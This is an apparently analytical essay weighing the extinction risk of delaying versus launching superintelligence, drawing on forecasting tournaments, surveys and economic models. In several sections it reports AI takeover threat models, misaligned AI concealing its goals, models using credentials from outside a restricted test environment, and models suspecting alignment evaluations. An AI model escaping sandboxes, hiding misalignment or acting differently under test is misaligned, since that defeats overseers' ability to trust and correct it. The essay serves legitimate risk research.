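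Engineered pathogens could get around some of these limits. RAND's team thought an attacker could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100 percent lethality. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they understood the danger. Isolation would work less well against a pathogen that spread for a long time without symptoms, because people would not know when to start. An attacker would also have to want to kill everyone. Forecasters whose arguments Williams collected doubted that states would choose a weapon they couldn't aim, but some thought a group with that goal might. Such groups are rare, though the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve agent attacks, had near-apocalyptic beliefs and tried to weaponise anthrax.

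Mirror bacteria would be synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and they might spread without human carriers. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them, because natural predators and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might all fail to stop them. An island can keep out a disease carried by travellers by closing its ports, but that might not keep out bacteria that live in the environment and infect crops. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so it's hard to say how far one would spread.

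Ordinary climate change would probably leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. In one model, clouds could break up at very high carbon dioxide levels and add another 8°C of warming, but the researchers stressed the uncertainty. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider direct extinction from climate change very unlikely, while other researchers complain that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases. RAND did find one way that changing the climate could kill everyone. A few hundred megatons of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries or longer, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic produced each year, but someone would have to make the gases on purpose and evade international monitoring.

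ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think technologies that nobody has built yet may well pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. Earlier scares provide only weak evidence either way. Physicists who assessed whether a particle collider might destroy the Earth put the chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 million. They could point out that cosmic rays have long collided at much higher energies without harm. There may be no similar natural precedent for a new kind of organism or weapon.

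### From collapse to extinction

Most of these disasters could destroy civilisation much more easily than they could kill the last few thousand people. But catastrophes can compound. A world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid, and cities would quickly become uninhabitable without power and food deliveries. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins still think extinction would be very hard to cause, even with several disasters together.

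Vermeer explains that extinction is hard to cause partly because killing everyone would take further action after society had started to collapse. Human attackers would struggle to do this because the collapse would probably incapacitate them too, and pandemics and famines do not target survivors. RAND's hypothetical AI would need to be able to keep operating without people. It would also need the goal of extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, and human helpers who did not realise or reveal what it was doing.

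Forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which people predicted disasters and debated their predictions, suggest how much less likely extinction might be than a catastrophe. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Among participants with strong forecasting records, the median chance by 2100 was 4 percent for a nuclear catastrophe and 0.074 percent for extinction from nuclear war, which suggests that about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction. The ratio is about one in 80 for engineered pathogens and one in 6 for AI. Dividing one median by another is crude, but these forecasters expected most catastrophes that don't involve AI to stop short of extinction.

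Ord's estimates, unlike the tournament's extinction figures, also count a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

### Ord's estimates and the tournament

Ord's figures are personal judgements of the risk of existential catastrophe over the century from 2020, and he offers them as a guide to the right order of magnitude. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions. Participants made individual forecasts, then debated them in teams and wrote up their reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

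Hadshar lists many of the tournament's results alongside Ord's figures. The table adds figures from McAleese, from Williams, and from discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A dash means there is no separate figure.

| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Domain experts, extinction by 2100 |
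|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered and natural pandemics | 3.3% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | – | – |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and similar | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 3.3% | – | – |
| Other human-made dangers | 2% | – | – |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

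The organisers kept extinction by pathogens out of the main debate because they feared that discussing it would produce dangerous ideas. They asked about it in separate surveys, where respondents gave no written reasons. Only seven biological-risk experts answered the last survey, so the 1.01 percent figure is particularly uncertain.

Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear war, but Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times higher. Engineered pandemics and his two categories for unforeseen and other human-made dangers make up about 96 percent of his risk from causes other than AI. The background risk therefore depends almost entirely on technologies that are still developing or don't yet exist.

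The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from all causes at 1 percent, but their figures for specific causes add up to only 0.47 percent, with AI accounting for 0.38 and pandemics, nuclear war and natural causes for the other 0.09. The gap may mean little, since medians of separate questions needn't add up, or it may be their allowance for dangers that nobody asked about.

### Yearly hazards

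A probability $p$ over $t$ years corresponds to a constant yearly hazard of

$$d = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{t}.$$

Excluding AI, Ord's figures combine to about 8.7 percent over 100 years, or 0.09 percent a year. The tournament's forecasts covered about 78 years. They give a low estimate of the background hazard if we add up only the named causes, and a higher one if we subtract AI from the total for all causes. The last column below applies the timing rule with the earlier values of 20 percent for step risk and 5 percent a year for safety progress.

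| Background hazard from | Per year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, likely ceiling from the record of *Homo* | 0.0001% | 181 years |
| Superforecasters, named causes | 0.0012% | 135 years |
| Superforecasters, total without AI | 0.008% | 97 years |
| Domain experts, named causes | 0.02% | 78 years |
| Domain experts, total without AI | 0.04% | 64 years |
| Ord, without AI | 0.09% | 48 years |

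The longest delays shouldn't be taken literally, since they assume this century's hazard continues into the next. But with these assumptions about AI, waiting for decades is better under every estimate. Waiting would be wrong from the start only if the background hazard exceeded 1.25 percent a year, or a 71 percent chance of extinction within a century.

The comparison is less comfortable for advocates of delay if each group's figures for other dangers go with the same group's view of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrived by 2070. AI experts said 6 percent. If we use those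 answers as rough stand-ins for the step risk, and Ord's 10 percent for Ord, then waiting lowers the total risk if safety progress exceeds the following rates:

- 0.8 percent a year for the superforecasters
- 0.6 percent for the experts
- 0.8 percent for Ord

These figures use the higher of each group's two background hazards. People who disagree enormously about the level of danger therefore need about the same rate of safety progress to justify a delay. The superforecasters' low background hazard means that waiting adds little risk, but because they also think the risk from AI is low, waiting can only reduce the total risk slightly.

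These hazards also differ somewhat from the ones the rule requires, because participants had to give their overall expectations for the century, including the chance that advanced AI arrives and changes the other risks. Williams suggests, for example, that some experts may have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen. If forecasters also expected AI to help prevent pandemics, their figures would understate the hazard under a long ban.

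The superforecasters also did not expect the hazard to stay constant. Their figures for extinction by nuclear war imply a yearly hazard about ten times higher after 2050 than before 2030, although their yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe does not rise. Either they expected later wars to be deadlier or they had trouble distinguishing one tiny probability from another. If the hazard really is rising, a few years of delay now would expose humanity to less risk than the century's average suggests.

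### Are the estimates too high, too low or meaningless?

Several things suggest the higher figures are too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism of Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics. They also cite a study that calls the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen "extremely low", though not zero. The tournament's experts were not a neutral sample, because the organisers recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which such concerns are common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of the risk from every source. That may reflect better judgement, but Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social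 group who often discuss forecasts together, which would make their answers easier for one another to guess.

The main argument that the figures are too low is that they leave out some risks. The biologists' warning about mirror bacteria came two years after the tournament, and nobody can list unforeseen technologies. A 2008 survey of risk experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, and most of that also came from emerging or future technology. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament*, considers whether events since 2022 have made the results obsolete. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the forecast chance of a global catastrophe rose from 30 to 38 percent in the year after the tournament. But the part due to AI rose from 6 to 15 percent, which is enough to explain the whole increase, so the change gives no reason to raise the background hazard.

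A more basic objection is that nobody can forecast such risks at all. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum essay, notes that there is little evidence that good short-range forecasters are also good at long-range forecasts, and that those who bet against extinction would not be alive to be proved wrong. The essay treats Ord's estimates as more reliable than any of the group forecasts. Its own figures for existential catastrophe from causes other than AI add up to about 5 percent by 2100, including 3 percentage points for unknown risks.

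How the question is asked may matter even more. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when researchers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

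Four months of argument barely changed participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, since a forecast about the distant future was unlikely to embarrass them.

Defenders of the tournament can point to its answers on questions where data exist. History suggests a 20 to 24 percent chance that by 2100 a natural pathogen will kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Alexander notes that superforecasters said 4 percent and experts 8, both reasonable answers given modern medicine. The two groups disagreed mainly about events that have never happened. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for biological risk while accepting that its forecasts may be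 wrong. Karger defends the tournament on the grounds that policy debates already rely on unstated guesses about these risks, and that a guess is easier to argue about once someone has written it down.

That seems right, but the numbers are more useful for comparing risks than for choosing a date. At 5 percent safety progress, a tenfold error in the background hazard changes the best delay by more than 40 years. But if the same bias inflates both the AI and background figures tenfold, the rate of safety progress needed to justify waiting hardly changes.

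### Can the hazard fall without superintelligence?

Science and technology have already reduced some natural risks. The forecasters expected far fewer deadly natural pandemics than history would suggest, citing vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95 percent of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins put the chance of such an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000, compared with a long-run average of about 1 in 5,000. Tracking shows that most of the known asteroids will miss Earth, and it would give people time to try to deflect one on course to hit.

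Arms control has a more mixed record. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than 80 percent since its peak in the 1980s, but tensions between nuclear powers have grown and important treaties have lapsed. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons, but leading states have run large programmes and some may be running secret ones now. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, none of which requires superintelligence.

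McAleese suggests that reducing other existential risks could make it safe to delay AI for longer. By Ord's estimates, most of the reduction would have to come from controlling engineered pathogens and technologies nobody has invented yet.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers and orders, and biologists can agree not to make mirror bacteria. But it's unclear whether such measures can keep up with advances in biotechnology. Most of the tournament's teams expected technology to give more people access to dangerous pathogens, and several forecasters thought creating them would be easier than defending against them. McAleese warns that if almost anyone could cause an existential catastrophe, preventing one might require universal surveillance or far better global coordination than exists today.

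## How dangerous is superintelligence, and how fast does waiting make it safer?

The timing rule depends on the step risk and the rate of safety progress, as well as the background hazard. Estimates of the step risk range from almost 0% to almost 100%. Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, so people on both sides of the delay debate are mostly guessing at it, often without saying so.

### Why a superintelligence might kill people

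A superintelligence could kill people without hating them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a short version of the argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that people consist of useful resources and depend on many more to survive. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has written that a machine indifferent to humans might wipe them out while pursuing something else, because the resources people are using could help it achieve most goals. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors describe a slower process, in which humans lose control of several parts of society without any AI seizing power.

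In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what would happen to people if misaligned AIs seized power. The AIs might kill people to gain or keep power, or might want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. But Greenblatt thinks industrial growth is the most likely cause of extinction. An AI-run economy could expand until it boiled the oceans or dismantled the Earth, which would kill everyone unless the AIs made some effort to keep them alive.

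Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and networks. They argue that an AI would have reason to treat people as a drain on resources only after machines had taken over everything from mining to chip-making, and that each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene. This argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone soon after escaping control. It is much weaker once the supply chain runs without people, and a superintelligence could speed up that change and wait for it.

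The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts that anyone is close to building a superintelligence. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that present systems improve themselves only within goals and tests that people have set, and expects humans to keep making the fundamental advances for the foreseeable future. If that's right, superintelligence will arrive later than many people fear, but launching one wouldn't necessarily be safe.

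### What people estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group whose members have strong records on shorter-range questions, collected forecasts from 11 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters from May and June 2026. The three groups answered quite different questions.

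| Who and when | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% |
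| Samotsvety, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 38% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | median 2% |
| AI experts, 2026 | The same, if progress is rapid | median 10% |

The researchers' median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice their median for extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the effect of the wording was as large as the lower median.

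The researchers also underestimated how fast AI would improve. They gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's models solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. That error suggests there is less time to prepare than the researchers thought, but it doesn't show whether they overestimated or underestimated the danger. Only 15 percent of the people contacted for the survey took part. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

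Samotsvety's members had spent more time on the question, and most had at least read a long report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk. Their forecasts of AI takeover still ranged from 3 to 91.5 percent. Five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining gave a combined forecast of 14 percent, compared with 25 percent for the whole group.

Selection can have a much larger effect than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50 percent when the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a question adapted from the researchers' survey. Agreement among answers can also mislead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that nine-tenths of 241 language models answered the survey question with a figure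 between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models learned from much of the same writing, so their answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones.

Prominent individuals' estimates of the risk range from 10 percent to over 95 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at over 95 percent and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives Hinton's figure as 50. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, though that need not mean extinction. Klainerman reports more recent estimates from people who have worked at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance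 of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They argue that developers train an AI without being able to choose what goals it ends up with, and that humanity would get only one attempt at controlling something much smarter than itself. Because their estimate assumes present methods, it is much closer to the step risk of launching today than a forecast for the whole century is. But to be that confident, they need to be nearly sure that the AI would have alien goals, that it would take over, and that it would spare no one. Greenblatt accepts that a takeover is a serious danger but finds it implausible that the AI would spare no one.

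Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, including a concerned group that gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe. Neither side changed its views much. They were closer on the chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30 percent and the concerned group at 40 percent. They therefore seem to disagree partly about how soon AI could cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

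### Whether losing control means extinction

Greenblatt guesses that a successful takeover by misaligned AIs would lead to extinction about 25 percent of the time, and that on average about half of all people alive would die. The main reason people might survive is that keeping them alive would take so few resources. Protecting them would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and forfeit less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss. But it might still fail to protect them if it were impatient or competing with other AIs, or if it never got round to something so unimportant to it.

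A commenter on the essay thinks there is at most a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would care even that much, arguing that developers who could make an AI really care about people would probably have aligned it well enough to avoid a takeover. On this view, a takeover would kill everyone at least 85 percent of the time.

Samotsvety's 25 percent chance of takeover implies a 6 percent chance of extinction under Greenblatt's guess, and at least 21 percent under the commenter's. The next table shows how much safety progress is needed, at each figure, for waiting to lower the total risk of extinction. It uses a background hazard of 0.04 percent a year, the higher of the two rates derived from the estimates of the tournament's domain experts.

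| Chance that a launch kills everyone | Example | Safety progress needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yudkowsky's lower bound | 0.002% |
| 21% | Samotsvety's takeover forecast with the commenter's guess | 0.15% |
| 6% | Samotsvety's takeover forecast with Greenblatt's guess | 0.6% |
| 1% | A moderate sceptic | 4% |
| 0.1% | A firm sceptic | 40% |

Greenblatt doesn't think the chance of literal extinction should much affect what anyone does, because a takeover would be terrible even if people survived it. That's reasonable for someone who wants to protect the long-term future. But for someone who only wants to prevent extinction, replacing the commenter's guess with Greenblatt's quadruples the required rate of safety progress.

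Most of these forecasts probably understate the risk of launching a superintelligence today. They average over the dates when forecasters expect one to arrive, so they reflect years of future safety work, and many include the chance that nobody ever builds it. Samotsvety's figures are higher when the question assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, although that question also covers more kinds of catastrophe. If the step risk is higher than these forecasts, the rates in the table are too demanding.

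### Guesses about safety progress

Safety progress is hard to measure directly because doing so would require measuring the probability of an event that can happen at most once, both before and after a period of research. McAleese's figure of one percentage point a year was an assumption, but some forecasts do imply a rate.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers two of their extinction questions in both 2022 and 2023. Neither median changed. One mean rose from 15.7 to 16.2 percent and the other fell from 20.5 to 19.4 percent. Over the same period, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. The stable extinction forecasts don't show that a year of safety research achieved nothing, because respondents who already expected that year's progress would have no reason to change their forecasts when it happened.

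The 2026 panel put the risk at 10 percent under rapid progress and 2 percent under slow progress. If that whole gap came from having more time to prepare, and slow progress delayed superintelligence by twenty years, safety progress would reduce the risk by about 8 percent a year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress was riskier because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But some of the experts may have pictured a slow world in which nobody builds superintelligence this century. Their lower figure would then reflect the absence of superintelligence, and couldn't be used to estimate how fast preparation makes it safer.

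Kokotajlo's views imply a somewhat faster rate. In a July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Even if governments followed *AI 2040: Plan A*, which delays superintelligence until 2040, Kokotajlo would expect roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe. A fall from 50 to 15 percent over about 11 years is a rate of 11 percent a year. The plan also makes AI research public and keeps any one group from monopolising AI, so the fall would not be due to waiting alone.

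If the background hazard is 0.04 percent, either rate would justify waiting for anyone who puts the extinction risk from building superintelligence above about 0.5 percent. But both rates are based on guesses by people who already expected more time to help.

### What the newest models show

AI developers can at least observe whether their models behave better from one generation to the next. Anthropic weakened the defences of a restricted environment to test whether its models would use credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

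That is a twelvefold improvement within a year, far faster than anyone thinks the step risk is falling. It shows that developers can quickly reduce a kind of misbehaviour they know about and can test for. A superintelligence would be most dangerous in situations they can't test, such as when it has a real opportunity to take over.

Models have also become more likely to notice tests. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic says that such suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety, although a model that suspects a test isn't necessarily hiding anything and might behave just as well without the suspicion. A delay that ends when tests look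 good depends as much on researchers' ability to confirm safety as on safety itself, and that ability could get worse even while safety improves.

Interpretability researchers try to get round the problem by looking inside a model instead of at its behaviour. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team stopped focusing on a complete explanation of neural networks and turned to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Jack Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account had proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already uses monitors that build on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

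Someone who favours delay could take this change of priorities as a sign that the deeper research needs more time than the present pace allows. A critic could answer that years of work on full explanation did not deliver it, so there's little reason to expect that more years will. The change fits both readings, but it suggests that some safety methods become useful quickly while others stall, so treating progress as a steady percentage per year is a rough simplification.

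### How fast capability is moving

The value of a month of safety research also depends on how much more capable AI becomes in that month. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks that a model completes with 50% success, based on how long they take skilled humans. This length was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year, and reaches up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

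The growth rate seems more certain than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is far messier than METR's tasks. Data from inside OpenAI suggest that its models reliably handle tasks only about 1/33 as long as extrapolations from METR's chart imply. A constant gap of that size would add about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would add more time.

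AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica's summary of the assessment, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI assistance tentatively accounts for 80 percent of the current acceleration. Depending on the benchmarks, the speed-up could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends heavily on the compounding, and research could run into bottlenecks, although METR found no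 obvious ones for the next year.

If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up AI development, a year of waiting could soon achieve what used to take two, but there are reasons to expect a smaller gain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, which is possible for some safety research but not for deciding whether a test would catch a deceptive model. AI may therefore help developers build stronger systems sooner than it helps them judge whether those systems are safe.

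Slowing capability growth would give safety researchers more time before AI reaches each level of capability. At the pace METR estimates, AI would go from tasks that take a person 27 hours to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, in 22 months. Halving the pace would add another 22 months. If the risk from this step is 20 percent, safety research during the extra months would lower it to about 18 percent if it reduces risk by 5 percent a year, or to about 14 percent if it reduces risk by 20 percent a year.

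### Is time more useful early or late?

That calculation treats a month of safety research as equally valuable whenever it happens, which many people on both sides of the debate doubt. Suppose safety progress is 2 percent a year while AI is still weak, because researchers can't study the dangerous systems yet, and 20 percent a year once they can. Ten years of early delay would then lower a 20 percent step risk to 16.4 percent, and so would one year of late delay. But the early delay would expose humanity to ten times as much background risk.

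Kokotajlo thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment if only humans did the research. But a billion human-level AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people might manage it in a few years, if they were themselves aligned. *Plan A* therefore lets AI advance to roughly the level of top human experts and pauses there.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a similar case about regulation. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the most serious risks would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough to require testing and let the government block dangerous models. Richards and colleagues would wait longer, because they expect warning signs well before AI could threaten extinction.

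Kokotajlo's condition that the AIs doing the research be aligned is hard to meet. A misaligned AI that understood its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, and meanwhile it would be advising people on how to align its successor. Such hidden failures also weaken the argument for waiting until there are warning signs. Without a pause, the most useful period for research might be very short. Kokotajlo expects that developers will need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart training with a different design, and thinks the delays would total much more than a few months.

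The case for using time early is strongest for work that doesn't need advanced models. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, and worries that even the first steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls for coordination among all the relevant companies and governments, which they could hardly arrange in the last few months before a launch. Technicians could start now on building ways to check compliance. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to one another, and verification would add an estimated 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

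None of this work requires slowing AI down yet. Early delay helps only if AI would otherwise advance too fast for the work to be finished, which the 2026 panel feared. AI researchers are divided about speed. Grace and colleagues asked them what speed of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35 percent chose slower, 38 percent faster and 27 percent the current speed. But 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, which it can do at any speed.

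A late pause would probably achieve more per year than an early one, if people can tell when to begin it and can already enforce it. Recognising the moment could be difficult at the present pace of AI progress. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and if METR's trend held, the length of tasks that the best models could complete grew by about 60 percent in that time.

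## Does slower technological progress make extinction more likely?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that slowing technology in general can make humanity less likely to survive, because it keeps people in dangerous conditions for longer and postpones the wealth that would pay for safety. This argument against delay does not depend on what a superintelligence could do for humanity. They object that earlier economists mostly compared growth with stagnation and assumed that stagnation was perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own models cover existential catastrophes that humans cause, so their figures include permanent losses of welfare as well as extinction.

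### Time spent at each level of technology

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the overall level of technology, $A$. Any level has dangerous features, such as the ability to engineer pathogens, and protective ones, such as the ability to make vaccines. If technology always advances, humanity passes through each level exactly once, and the risk it runs there is the yearly hazard multiplied by the time it stays. Adding this up over all levels gives the cumulative risk,

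$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{h(A)}{v(A)}\,dA,$$

where $h(A)$ is the yearly hazard at level $A$ and $v(A)$ is the speed at which technology passes through it. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is $e^{-X}$. Speed is in the denominator, so moving faster through any stretch lowers the risk. A stretch with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year adds 0.1 to $X$ if it takes 50 years, and only 0.05 if it takes 25.

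This holds even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one. People living through an acceleration would see the hazard rise and might think accelerating was a mistake, but they would have had to pass through those levels anyway.

The argument requires $X$ to be finite, so the hazard must eventually fall towards zero, and fast enough. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary acceleration can't change that. Stagnation makes catastrophe certain even when a safe future was within reach, because the hazard stays at some positive level permanently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and repeating the century enough times would presumably end in disaster.

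The result in favour of speed applies to lasting changes, where humanity reaches every future level of technology earlier or later than it otherwise would have. A pause may have only a temporary effect. If technology eventually catches up completely with where it would have been, the pause changes the risk only while technology is behind. It lowers the total risk if the postponed technologies would have made the world more dangerous in the meantime, and raises it if they would have made the world safer.

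### Can wealth buy safety?

So far the model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by letting society give up some consumption in exchange for safety. If $x$ is the share of possible consumption that people keep, then

$$C = Ax, \qquad h = c\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0, \quad \beta > 1.$$

Here $C$ is actual consumption and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how strongly technology raises the hazard if nobody acts to reduce it, and $\beta$ measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Requiring $\beta$ to exceed $\alpha$ means a society could make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all extra output on safety.

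A poor society does best to give up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises as technology advances. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and survival becomes worth more to them, until they start giving up some consumption for safety and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. The curve can arise even if the people in charge care little about the distant future. The prospect of faster growth also reduces the hazard immediately, because people have more reason to protect a better future.

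Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Long-term survival is possible if each doubling of consumption adds less welfare than the one before. If each adds the same amount, people never spend enough on safety to avoid an eventual catastrophe. Macroeconomists usually estimate that each doubling adds less, and the paper's simulation uses a standard value.

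The simulation starts in 1949 and reaches the present in its 75th year, with a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year and technology growing by 2 percent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now. From the present onward, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ever. Suppose technology suddenly jumped ten years ahead. Humanity would skip ten years of hazard, which removes

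$$0.001\int_0^{10} e^{0.02t}\,dt \approx 0.011$$

from the cumulative risk and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

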